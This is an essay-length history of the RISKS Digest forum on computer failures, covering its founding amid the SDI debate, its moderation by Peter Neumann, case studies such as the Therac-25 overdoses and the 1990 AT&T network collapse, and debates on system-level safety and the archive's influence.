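# The RISKS Digest and how computer scientists think about risk

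## Why the forum was founded and how it worked, 1984 to 1986

The RISKS Digest was an online forum about computer system failures and the harm they cause. Readers sent in reports and opinions, a moderator chose among them and added comments, and the digest went out as plain text by email and through Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Its full name was The ACM Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems. The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a professional society of computer scientists founded in 1947. Peter G. Neumann moderated the forum from August 1985 until its most recent issue, in April 2026, a month before he died.

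Neumann had worked with computers for three decades when he began running the forum. *The Dean of Disaster*, Garfinkel's 1993 profile in *Wired* magazine, traces his career from Harvard in 1953 to Bell Labs, where he headed the company's part in Multics, an early attempt at a reliable and secure computer system. Each time he tried to design a system with no weak links, new ones appeared. He then moved to SRI International, a research institute in California. In 1976 he founded Software Engineering Notes (SEN), the newsletter of the ACM's software engineering group, and used it to collect accounts of systems that had not worked as expected. In June 1983, two years before the forum began, he went through the old issues to prepare for a panel on computers and human safety, and posted the most interesting cases online as *Computer Disasters* (1983).

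### The founding

By 1984, worry about computer failure had spread beyond specialists. In *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, the historian Devin Kennedy (2025) cites two 1981 studies in which the US Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD each warned of "societal vulnerability" to computer breakdowns. Computer scientists responded in 1984 with a public statement meant to strengthen confidence in the reliability of their systems. The ACM's governing Council passed a resolution on the subject on 8 October of that year, and Neumann later opened the forum's first issue with it.

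The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was more divisive. President Reagan had announced this shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983, and the press called it Star Wars. According to Garfinkel, some Council members wanted the ACM to condemn SDI publicly as too risky, and the rest refused. As a compromise, the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, asked Neumann to head the society's Committee on Computers and Public Policy and to open a public forum on the risks of computing. Neumann told Garfinkel that an online newsgroup "seemed like the most effective way to do that".

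Neumann's own later account, *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* (2008), recalls a long debate about the ACM's role in "representing real-world concerns" but does not name SDI as its cause. He refers readers to Goldberg's February 1985 message in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine. A MetaFilter thread, *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015), quotes her phrase about an "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers". Still, the first issue fits Garfinkel's version. RISKS 1.1, dated 1 August 1985, carried a summary of Goldberg's message, part of the forum's charter and a list of incidents taken from SEN. Although the Council had declined to rule on SDI, the first issue of its new forum also carried several items on the subject, including coverage of the software engineer David Parnas's resignation from a government advisory panel.

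Peter Denning, who sat on the Council that approved the forum, wrote in the tenth-anniversary issue, *RISKS DIGEST 17.22* (1995), that members had hoped for some order in a chaotic discussion. They had also feared that a few loud people would take over the forum, or that interest would die within a couple of years.

### How an issue was made

The second issue, *RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), sent out on 28 August, shows the forum's routine. It began with news that Neumann had gathered from the papers. A leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant had injured 135 people. Nobody had yet programmed the plant's computer to recognise the chemical, aldicarb oxime, and an operator misread the output as a sign of methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked in the Bhopal disaster. A space shuttle launch had been put off when a backup computer failed 25 minutes before lift-off. A judge had awarded $1.25 million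 to the families of three lobstermen lost in a storm, after the government left a weather buoy broken for three months.

The mail came next. People had written some of it for the forum, but much of it came from elsewhere, including a *Wall Street Journal* article that a reader had typed in whole, a message from a software engineering digest, and a quarrel from Stanford's bulletin board. Neumann cut where he saw fit. He left out one Stanford message as "total gibberish" and replaced a long paper on nuclear war with its section headings and directions for fetching the file. He inserted his own remarks into other people's text in square brackets, signed PGN.

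In a letter printed in the issue, Bob Carter of Rutgers University liked the idea of the forum but doubted that Neumann had thought it through. Neumann replied in brackets that he should hope not, since it was "a cooperative venture". Carter's main complaint was that the forum cast its net "altogether too widely", and he wrote that SDI in particular was already discussed on ARMS-D, an online digest about arms control. He wanted RISKS to concentrate on serious hardware and software failures, which no existing list covered and which he expected to lead to lawsuits over defective design. He also objected to a jokey SEN headline in the first issue's list of disasters.

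Neumann gave way on very little of this. He agreed that serious failures mattered most, but nobody could read the hundreds of boards then on the network, and many readers on other networks could not reach them at all, so some duplication was tolerable. He would try to keep it at the end of each issue. As for the balance of subjects, he did not intend to write the whole forum himself and looked forward to Carter's help. Carter's own position was not quite consistent either, since the same letter asked Neumann to add a subject, the health of people who worked all day at computer screens. ("Fine topic!" said the bracket.)

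Carter lost that argument, mostly because, as Neumann had told him, the forum printed what its readers sent. *RISKS-1.46* (Neumann, 1986) lists the contents of the 45 issues that went out between August 1985 and the end of January 1986, and SDI or Star Wars appears by name in 25 of them.

Scott Rose, another correspondent in RISKS 1.2, was troubled by a different weakness of that arrangement. No reader had told RISKS about an air traffic control failure that the newspapers had covered, probably because each assumed that a dozen others would. Someone had cut a cable carrying radar data to the control centre at Aurora, Illinois. The backup did not cope, the system went up and down repeatedly, and several aircraft came close to colliding. Rose suggested forwarding all messages automatically, with the moderator filtering only if trouble arose. Neumann kept the moderated digest and told people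 to ask first if they feared repeating someone. By February 1986, the masthead in Neumann's *RISKS-2.15* (1986) carried a standing rule that contributions should be "relevant, sound, in good taste, objective, coherent, concise, nonrepetitious".

Readers received the digest by email or on Usenet, where it appeared first as fa.risks, then as mod.risks, and finally as comp.risks, the name it kept. Usenet delivery could be slow. One site logged the arrival of Neumann's *RISKS-1.10* (1985) thirteen days after it was posted. Email subscribers received the digest sooner, and their replies could fill the next issue within a day or two.

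In the case of the broken buoy, for example, readers soon disputed whether the court had blamed the weather service for a bad forecast or for neglecting its equipment. In Neumann's *RISKS-1.6* (1985), Herb Lin, who had written a study of missile-defence software, recalled a press report that the court had found negligence because officials knew about the buoy and had not repaired it. He added that the service denied that a working buoy would have changed its forecast. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at a NASA research centre, asked whether the service had said so in testimony or only after losing. Neumann's original summary had run all these points together in one sentence. Within ten days, the forum also had figures on the topic Carter had suggested. The same issue carried a long extract from a government study of radiation from computer screens, which put the yearly dose to a person sitting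 two inches from a typical screen at 150 millirem, against a guideline of 500. The study suspected that working conditions were the main cause of users' complaints.

SEN, the newsletter that had supplied the forum's first list of incidents, printed excerpts from RISKS in each issue, according to SRI International's *Risks Forum* page. Neumann edited both until 1994, when he handed SEN to Will Tracz. In July 1990, at the urging of Denning and others, he added a monthly column in *Communications of the ACM* that became Inside Risks. Members of the ACM committee, including Denning, Parnas and the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, reviewed each proposed column before it ran, a step the digest did not have.

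### Could anyone trust the software for SDI?

Parnas had served on the panel that advised the Defense Department on computing for SDI. When he resigned, he submitted a set of short essays and insisted that their conclusions did not rest on political judgments. *Communications of the ACM* reprinted the essays in December 1985 as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. A *Boston Globe* story had put the case against SDI bluntly, saying that a realistic test of the system "would require a practice nuclear war" and that perfecting it would take a series of them.

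Martin Moore, a software analyst at Eglin Air Force Base, disagreed with that sentence in RISKS 1.2. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys missiles when they stray toward populated areas. Nobody could fully test that system either, since a full test would mean blowing up a missile. Yet a failure to fire could kill thousands, and a false alarm could destroy a space shuttle. Moore thought the risk was acceptably low because of known techniques for building fault-tolerant software. He also argued that some system would sooner or later hold life-and-death authority over the planet, and that if first-rate people refused to work on it, second-rate people would build it.

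Moore's example shows that society already relies on software that nobody can fully test, but a report in the same issue gives a reason to doubt that it carries over to SDI. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, had spent a day with Parnas's former panel. He told its members that every tenfold increase in a program's size brings a new set of dominant problems, so experiments with million-line prototypes could not guarantee a system of ten million lines. The panel had already accepted Parnas's view that present techniques could not produce the software then proposed. Its members hoped to change the problem into one they could solve, and they treated reliability as one of the requirements they could relax. Someone proposed putting the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watching it run, but the reply was that this would not test the modes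 that mattered. Horning did not claim that such a system could never be deployed, but he expected its builders to sacrifice reliability, because it is hard to see before deployment and harder to add afterwards.

Moore had earlier sent in a table that put numbers on the question. It assumed that weapons platforms in orbit would fail independently. Lin thought it much more likely that whatever disabled one would disable others. "Good point," Moore replied in RISKS 1.10, and he worked out the difference, with J and K standing for the failures of two platforms. If the failures are independent, P(K|J) = P(K), so losing one platform does not change the probability of losing the other. If they are coupled, P(K|J) is far larger than P(K|not J). For instance, an enemy trick that hides a missile from one platform will probably hide it from the rest.

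Moore took a system of 100 platforms in which one had already failed in this way. With P(K|J) at 0.7, the chance that at least 30 platforms would still respond correctly was about 51 percent. At 0.9, the chance of at least 10 was 54 percent, and at 0.99, the chance of at least 5 was a third of one percent. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the other 99 platforms fail independently of each other after the first failure, and identical software would tend to fail everywhere at once. Moore admitted that he had no idea how common coupled failures would be compared with independent ones, although his argument depended on that number.

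In a letter of 31 July 1985, John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained that SDI's software critics were speaking beyond their competence to help a political cause (McCarthy, 1985). On the Stanford board he added that no accepted principle of computer science shows that a mathematically possible program "cannot be written and debugged", though he admitted that he did not know the literature on software engineering. Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised a paper he had not read. Parnas's actual claim was weaker and, he thought, safer. He argued that engineers might write a correct program, but they could not know with confidence that it met its specification or that the specification was right. He reasoned partly that software does not behave like a continuous function, so a test that succeeds on one input gives little assurance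 about nearby inputs.

These two positions are compatible, although the heated exchange obscured this. A program can be possible to write but impossible to certify. McCarthy came close to granting this in RISKS 1.10, where he argued that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure that it did. He meant this as reassurance, since a Soviet government unsure how well the system would work would have less reason to strike before it was finished. But in the same message he maintained that the programs could be written and verified, given suitable physics and dedicated work. John Shore, writing in the same issue, thought the uncertainty counted against SDI, because the United States could hardly promise to dismantle its missiles in return for a defense that nobody could show to work. Parnas had the stronger argument on this narrow question, and nobody in the exchange described a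 test that would have settled it.

McCarthy suspected plain partisanship, but Parnas's comments in RISKS 1.6 are evidence against that, at least in Parnas's case. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and well-known critic of his field, had objected to SDI as a technical answer to a moral problem. Parnas agreed that non-technical solutions were needed, but his own objection was that the shield would be untrustworthy. He wrote that everyone should want an impenetrable shield if one could be had.

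### The risks of not using computers

McCarthy's other objection was to the design of the forum. He had first raised it on the Stanford board in August, and Neumann reprinted the note in RISKS 1.2 with the comment that "both inaction and non-use can be risky", citing the unrepaired buoy and the Union Carbide leak. In the full version, *The risks of not using some technology*, published in RISKS 1.7 on 8 September, McCarthy (1985) argued that these risks are real but "it takes imagination to think of them". Suppose that a civil liberties campaign delays the linking of police computers, and an officer stops a murderer for a traffic offence but lets him go because the warrant is in another jurisdiction's system. If the man kills again, no reporter will mention that the computers were not linked, and nobody will sue the campaigners. McCarthy asked whether a group that delays a computer system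 by lawsuit is morally or legally liable for deaths that the delay causes.

Besides that invented case, McCarthy gave a real one. When someone stole his wallet in 1979, American Express, which had an online system, gave him a new card number during the call. Visa's clerk had to look him up on microfiche and call back, and the company then issued a new number without cancelling the old one. McCarthy thought that customers had for years suffered bills they couldn't get corrected because firms processed corrections in batches on tape, and that computer professionals with a social conscience had shown no interest in the problem.

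Leveson, Lin, Parnas and Nicholas Spies replied in RISKS 1.8, dated the same day, under the heading "Risks of omission". Five days later, in RISKS 1.12, Jerry Saltzer discussed the "Risk of Non-application of Technology" and Weizenbaum responded to McCarthy's remarks.

Neumann had already met a milder form of the complaint. In RISKS 1.6, Dave Brandin had asked whether anyone was sending in good news, such as lives saved with the aid of a computer. Neumann gave the example of a program for diagnosing heart disease that greatly reduced the number of missed cases, but he added that doctors who trust the program for that reason may be less likely to question it when it does miss one. This is a fair point about the program, but it does not answer McCarthy. Missed cases that become rarer and harder to catch may still do less harm in total than the old ones did, and working that out requires counting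 the patients the program helped. The forum relied on reports of failure and had no regular way to collect that count.

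## From single failures to a view of whole systems, 1986 to 2012

Most of what readers sent to RISKS concerned lost money, time or privacy. Jonathan Jacky, who worked on radiation therapy software, wrote about medical electronics in *Inside RISKS*, a column in Communications of the ACM. He found that the forum's reports of documented deaths or serious injuries unequivocally due to a computer system's design were "very rare". The exception he described was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987.

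### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of these machines in the United States and Canada. The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it made X-rays by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target, and a metal cone evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

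Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the history together from lawsuits and regulators' files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to stop it. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and used software for much of their work instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by adapting older code. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It nevertheless gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

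The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A normal treatment dose is around 200 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers called back and said it could not.

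Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and showed "no dose", so the operator pressed the P key to proceed, four times in all. This was standard practice because the machines often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude".

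That figure made the next accident harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied to their enquiry with two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given such an improvement in safety.

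On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining lines and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting off the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

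AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine, could not reproduce the message and suggested an electrical problem. Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, said they also told him that AECL knew of no other overexposures, although the company had already investigated the Hamilton accident. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and the machine gave another man an overdose that killed him within three weeks.

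Hager took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The speed of her editing was the important factor. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

The program ran several tasks at once, which passed information to each other through shared variables. When the operator entered a mode, the keyboard task stored it in a two-byte variable. One task read the first byte and moved the turntable to match. A second task read the other byte, looked up the beam settings for that mode and then spent about eight seconds setting the bending magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections during this time and start again if it found one. But it set the magnets one at a time, with a delay for each, and checked for corrections only while a certain flag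 was on. The program turned this flag off at the end of the first delay.

If the operator made a correction after that moment, it appeared on the screen and the turntable task acted on it, but the task that set the beam did not detect it. An experienced operator could change "x" to "e" and return to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds ended. The turntable was then in the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The instruments that measured the dose saturated, which is probably why the console showed an underdose.

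Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then wondered about his own machine, an older Therac-20 used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students started, it blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week, then worked without trouble for months. Borger found that the students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences blew the fuses. The Therac-20 had the same bug, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so for years the fault had been only a nuisance.

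This comparison is the best evidence in the case because it is close to a controlled experiment. The two machines had the same software error, and only the one without independent hardware protection injured anyone. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety "is not a quality of the software itself" but of the system that uses it. They also thought that correcting bugs one at a time would not solve the problem. In January 1987, after AECL had begun making corrections, a different software error caused a second overdose at Yakima. AECL recalled the machine that year and added hardware safeguards.

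The Therac-25 history also qualifies Jacky's remark about how rare such deaths were, because some of that apparent rarity must have come from missing reports. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices, and the regulator apparently did not learn of the Georgia accident until after the Tyler ones. Leveson and Turner cite a congressional study that found that the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

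### The AT&T collapse

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network began to fail. The failure lasted nine hours, blocked more than 50 million calls and cost the company over $60 million in lost calls, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper that draws on press coverage and Neumann's book. AT&T carried over 70 percent of US long-distance traffic through 114 large computerised switches, and had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down.

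Eleven days later, Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, gave RISKS readers an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, from the trade magazine *Telephony*. It began with a fault in some equipment attached to the New York switch. The switch started a routine recovery that took four to six seconds, and it sent the switches linked to it a signal to stop sending calls. So far everything had worked as intended. (Burke gives a different trigger, a self-test which indicated that the switch was near its load limit. The rest of the sequence is the same in both accounts.)

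The trouble came when the New York switch recovered. Until mid-December, a recovering switch had signalled that it was working again, and its neighbours had double-checked. AT&T had then loaded new software into all 114 switches to make this faster. The recovered switch now just began sending calls, and a neighbour treated the first call message as evidence that it was back. The neighbour then updated its records, and its software failed if a second message arrived from New York during the update, less than ten milliseconds after the first.

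Burke traces the failure to one misplaced instruction in a program written in C. The program should have finished handling the second message before going on to the next stage. But a programmer had put a "break" in one branch, and in C a "break" exits the whole surrounding block of cases, not just the branch. The program therefore skipped the step that set up pointers to the message's data, went on to the next stage, and overwrote information it needed.

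The switch's error-checking software detected the damage and, to keep the problem from spreading, took the switch out of service and reset it. A backup processor took over, received another pair of closely spaced messages, and failed in the same way. The switch then signalled to its neighbours that it was not accepting calls. When it recovered a few seconds later, it sent out the backlog of calls close together, and some neighbours received a second message while still updating their records. These switches repeatedly failed, recovered and passed the problem on, until engineers reduced the load on the signalling network and the messages were far enough apart for the switches to stop failing.

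AT&T had plenty of spare equipment. Each switch could choose among 14 routes for a call and had a backup processor, and the switches constantly monitored each other for malfunctions. *Ghost in The Machine* (1990), *Time* magazine's report, described dozens of backup computers that took over "only to exhibit the same bizarre symptoms". Spare equipment protects against faults confined to one unit, such as a burnt-out part, but does little against a design error that every unit contains. Herb Lin had raised the same objection about SDI's weapons platforms. In the AT&T network, the normal recovery process also delivered the messages that caused the next failure, so each successful recovery put the neighbouring switches at risk.

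Not everyone on the forum accepted the company's explanation at once. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, wrote that a hacker had been telephoning journalists to say that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch at the time of the crash. Spafford thought they might have caused the crash, been there without causing it, or made up the story to become famous. Neumann added in brackets that AT&T was certain of its account and could reproduce the flaw in its test network. The hackers might still have been inside the switch, but the flaw could explain the failures without them.

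### What Neumann drew from the cases

Ten years after starting the forum, Neumann (1995) collected these and hundreds of other cases in the book *Computer-Related Risks*. Yee (1995), reviewing the book, found that most of it consisted of "fairly straightforward descriptions" of incidents, though good ones that included the facts newspapers usually left out. The Times Higher Education review *Accidents waiting to happen* complained that the book only briefly mentioned formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and reason about software, and that its index had no entry for standards. Readers have to gather the general argument from the book's short analytical sections and from Neumann's later papers and columns.

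One of those sections is titled "Weak Links and Multiple Causes". The Therac-25 overdoses are an obvious example, since they took a timing error, missing interlocks, an unexplained error message, operators used to false alarms and a company that did not connect its own reports. Another is the four-hour collapse in 1980 of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In a February 2007 column, reprinted in Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2007* (2007), Neumann attributed it to memory errors that nothing checked for, combined with a weak method of clearing out old data. He also wrote in the column that a single failure triggered each of a series of big power cuts. This fits the claim about multiple causes if one separates the trigger from the conditions that let it spread.

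The longer an investigator looks, the more causes they will find, and somebody still has to decide which ones mattered. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the poor user interface among the reasons two patients died. Leveson and Turner had called the interface "really a side issue", although they granted that some features made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety. Asking which single change would have stopped most of the harm is more useful for preventing the next accident. For the Therac-25, that change was fairly clearly to add the protection it lacked, since the Therac-20 had that protection and hurt nobody.

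Neumann's second claim was that safety and security are emergent properties. A 2022 column of his in Communications of the ACM describes these as properties that often cannot be derived from the components alone and appear only in the total system. Designers should therefore write safety and security down as requirements for the whole system. The Therac bug, which was harmless in one machine and lethal in another, is a clear example. Neumann's 2007 column gives a larger one from the European power grid. On 4 November 2006, engineers in northern Germany planned to shut down a line over the river Ems so that a ship could pass. They arranged replacement power and ran simulations to show that it would be enough. These preparations dealt properly with the line, but the danger was in how the rest of the grid would respond. Nobody made a second check of the loads that the shutdown had created, and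 the overload spread across the continent. About 10 million people in six countries lost power.

His third claim was that layers of protection can themselves cause trouble. In notes for a 2002 talk, published by ISODARCO, an Italian school on disarmament, he wrote that critical systems need "strength in depth" but in practice have "weakness in depth". Backup was one of his favourite examples. His 2006 paper on the risks of untrustworthiness listed unreliable backup among a few typical problem areas, along with networks that were not robust. In 1991, a wrongly configured emergency power supply shut down New York's three airports for four hours. The generators were running, but the telephone equipment drew on standby batteries until they were empty.

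An online supplement to the book, by Neumann (1999), describes another failure in Finland, where a main line and its reserve both failed because they ran through the same physical circuit, despite an agreement to keep them apart. It also describes a case in Singapore that went better. In October 1994 a bug in new software knocked out two-thirds of the country's telephone lines, and engineers restored service in about five hours. Neumann thought it fortunate that the old backup system was still running beside the new one. The outcome in all these cases depended on whether the backup shared a fault, a cable or a power source with the system it protected. The phrase "weakness in depth" can wrongly suggest that backup itself was the problem.

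The fourth claim is the theme of Neumann's 2012 Communications of the ACM column, *The Foresight Saga, Redux*, which argues that choices made to save money or effort now can do serious damage later. Software companies release products with known bugs because it is cheaper to let customers find the rest. Bad interfaces and problematic hardware instructions remain in use for decades because newer products must still work with older ones. Neumann also applied the argument to the financial crisis, in which investors could take their profits and leave before the long-term losses arrived.

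AECL's decision not to duplicate the old interlocks fits the claim well, and Leveson and Turner noted that more companies were deciding such hardware was not worth the expense. The AT&T change fits less neatly. It sped up recovery, which was meant to improve reliability, and the new software had passed layers of testing and worked through the busy Christmas season. In hindsight, the double-check looks like a precaution AT&T should have kept, but Neumann's rule didn't give the company a way to identify beforehand which of its many small improvements was dangerous.

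By 1999 Neumann believed that events had confirmed his view. In the supplement he reports many new instances of old problems and "relatively few new types of problems", and judges the book's conclusions at least as relevant as before. One of his cases is the European rocket Ariane 5, which exploded in 1996 because its builders had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without testing it for the new rocket's higher acceleration. AECL had also reused code from older machines in a new one. This repetition suggests that engineers were not learning from earlier accidents. It is weaker evidence for Neumann's categories, because he both drew them up and sorted the new cases into them.

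### Normal accidents and better design

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, meaning that failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand as they happen. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one part affects the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, however rarely they occur.

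The AT&T collapse matches this description closely. One device for recovering from faults interacted with another, and the failure depended on gaps of a few thousandths of a second between messages. Seese said that messages farther apart would not have set it off, and the engineers stopped the collapse by reducing the traffic, which loosened the coupling. But a designer at AT&T had tightened the coupling only a month before, and could have chosen otherwise. Perrow would see a system prone to accidents, but Neumann saw a fault that better design might have prevented.

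In July 2007 Perrow wrote in Neumann's own column in Communications of the ACM that the United States was bad at preventing disasters and should therefore shrink its targets, for example by moving people off flood plains and hazardous materials out of cities. He also worried that so much critical infrastructure ran on Microsoft software and wanted more variety in operating systems.

Parnas replied in the August column that variety helps only under certain conditions. Two pumps are safer than one if either can do the whole job, if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail, if their designs are different enough not to share mistakes, and if they work well together. He thought computer systems met few of these conditions. Different operating systems had copied from each other, and programmers tended to overlook the same situations. Mixing systems that did not work well together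 could even make failures more frequent, much as asking 30 percent of drivers to use the other side of the road would not make traffic safer. AT&T's switches could do each other's work, but the failure of one made others more likely to fail, and their designs shared the same mistakes. Two separately written versions of the switch software might have contained the damage, but the engineers would have had to make both versions agree on every signal, including the one that announced a recovery.

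Neumann took up both columns in September. He accepted that much remained to be done, and added that Parnas might have mentioned "the urgent need for pervasive use" of good software engineering, which Parnas had helped to develop since the 1970s. Neumann did not expect perfection from it, and he advised developers to assume that weaknesses will exist and to try to compensate for them. Perrow could have accepted that advice. The two disagreed mainly about how much compensation can achieve, and neither man's cases could settle the question, because accidents that good design prevents are seldom reported.

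Neumann spent much of his career trying to build the better design. From 1973 to 1983 he worked at SRI on PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, which Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* describes as a formally specified, layered system based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use a particular resource, such as a piece of memory, in particular ways. In CHERI, a project that SRI began with the University of Cambridge in 2010, Neumann and his colleagues built capabilities into the processor. Each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, carries limits on which memory the program can use it to reach and what the program can do there. The hardware checks these limits each time the program uses the pointer.

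The 2012 column in Communications of the ACM describes this kind of hybrid design and stresses that old software can run securely beside new, highly trustworthy software. This addresses one of Neumann's own complaints, since customers who need their old programs will not buy a safer machine that cannot run them.

CHERI deals with a large class of security holes, but it would have helped little in either case above. The Therac-25's tasks read and wrote only memory they were allowed to use, and the error was in their timing. In AT&T's switches, capability hardware might have blocked the bad write. But the existing software already detected the damage from that write and reset the switch, and the reset spread the failure.

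## Who used the archive, and what it can prove

Neumann based his account of whole systems on the digest's archive, where every back issue was free online. Tributes to the digest are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how readers used it.

### Readers and users

Nobody had a firm count of the readers. In a 1993 profile, Garfinkel wrote that "hundreds of thousands of people" knew Neumann for moderating the forum. In the interview printed with it, Neumann put the readership at "somewhere around 100,000" but added that he had no way of guessing. The Star's *Peter G. Neumann, who warned of computer security risks, dies at 93* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times obituary, repeats the higher figure without giving a source. In *Annual Report Relating to the ACM Risks Forum* (2024), Neumann called the readership "considerable, but not easy to estimate".

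The surveys of Usenet at the time could not have settled the matter. Reid (1993) estimated each newsgroup's worldwide readership from a sample of sites. A program at each sampled site searched users' files and counted people as readers of a group if they had had the chance to look at a single message. The number of sites was also in doubt. BMACLENN (1991), in *Usenet, Listserv, and E-Journals*, thought Reid's estimate of 40,000 might be too low and the true figure could be 150,000. The searches would also have missed everyone who received the digest by email.

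What people made from the archive is better evidence of its influence. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld in Germany, compiled an online compendium of computer-related accidents. His acknowledgement, *The RISKS Forum*, states that the compendium "relies heavily on RISKS comments". He also copied material directly, including an issue from December 1996, RISKS Digest (1996) 18.66, to which he had contributed. The digest itself therefore influenced the compendium, but this also means that the two collections are not independent, so an accident that appears in both may still rest on one report.

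The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, cites Neumann for its statement that accidents involving software and computers occur in nearly all fields of industry. Garfinkel credited RISKS with some of the earliest descriptions of Clipper, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency had proposed. This shows that the digest spread news early, but not that it affected what happened to the chip.

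There is less evidence of the archive's use in teaching. Neumann wrote in his 2024 report that his RISKS work served "vital educational roles", but he named no course. He did use the cases in his own teaching. *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2002), an index of the cases, was among the papers for a course at ISODARCO. In the RISKS Forum's tenth-anniversary issue, a reader named Karl Reinsch listed four works from his university reading list that had taught him about the limits of computers, and the digest was not one of them. He complained that RISKS was preaching to the converted, because most of its readers were computer professionals.

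In election security, the credit goes mainly to Neumann personally. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, writes in *Remembering Peter Neumann* on the Shostack + Friends Blog that Neumann had a "dramatic influence" on how people think about elections as a systems problem. Shostack recalls that in the late 1990s or early 2000s, Neumann told him to read the thesis of Rebecca Mercuri, a student Neumann was advising, who wrote the first computer science doctorate on election safety. Neumann explained that the requirements for an election drive the design of the system, and that no design can satisfy them all. For example, voters need to know that their votes counted, but they shouldn't be able to prove to a buyer how they voted.

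The digest had covered elections from the beginning. In RISKS 1.2, Neumann mentioned newspaper articles on possible computer fraud in elections, including recent ones in the Philippines. His index of cases also had a separate section on election problems, which he had last updated in March 2014 (Neumann, 2015). Shostack had read RISKS for years and first contributed in May 1994, but he traces his view of voting to what Neumann told him and to Mercuri's thesis, not to anything he read in an issue.

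### Studies that counted failures

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, tried to count the deaths from accidents involving computers. *Computer-related accidental death* (MacKenzie, 1994) defines each word of its title, then divides the deaths into those with physical causes, such as hardware faults, those due to software errors, and those due to the way people and computers worked together. He found that design faults alone rarely caused a death. He considered his data inadequate and called for systematic collection.

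*Hi-tech, low tech, best tech* (1996), a Times Higher Education review of the book in which the study reappeared, gives MacKenzie's worldwide total of deaths as under 2,000. The reviewer, the engineer Eric Laithwaite, thought the subject so grey that MacKenzie should have left it alone. He objected in particular to counting 28 American servicemen who died in the Gulf War when a computer failure prevented the interception of a Scud missile. He argued that the real cause was the people who ordered the missile to be fired. This goes too far, since by that standard no failure of a defence could ever cause a death. But anyone who counts such deaths needs a rule for events with several causes, and a different rule would give a different total.

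MacKenzie did not think the low number was a reason to relax. People who believe computers are safe may use them in ways that make them dangerous, while people who fear them may take enough care to make them safe. If he was right, the kind of worry that RISKS encouraged may have helped keep the total low.

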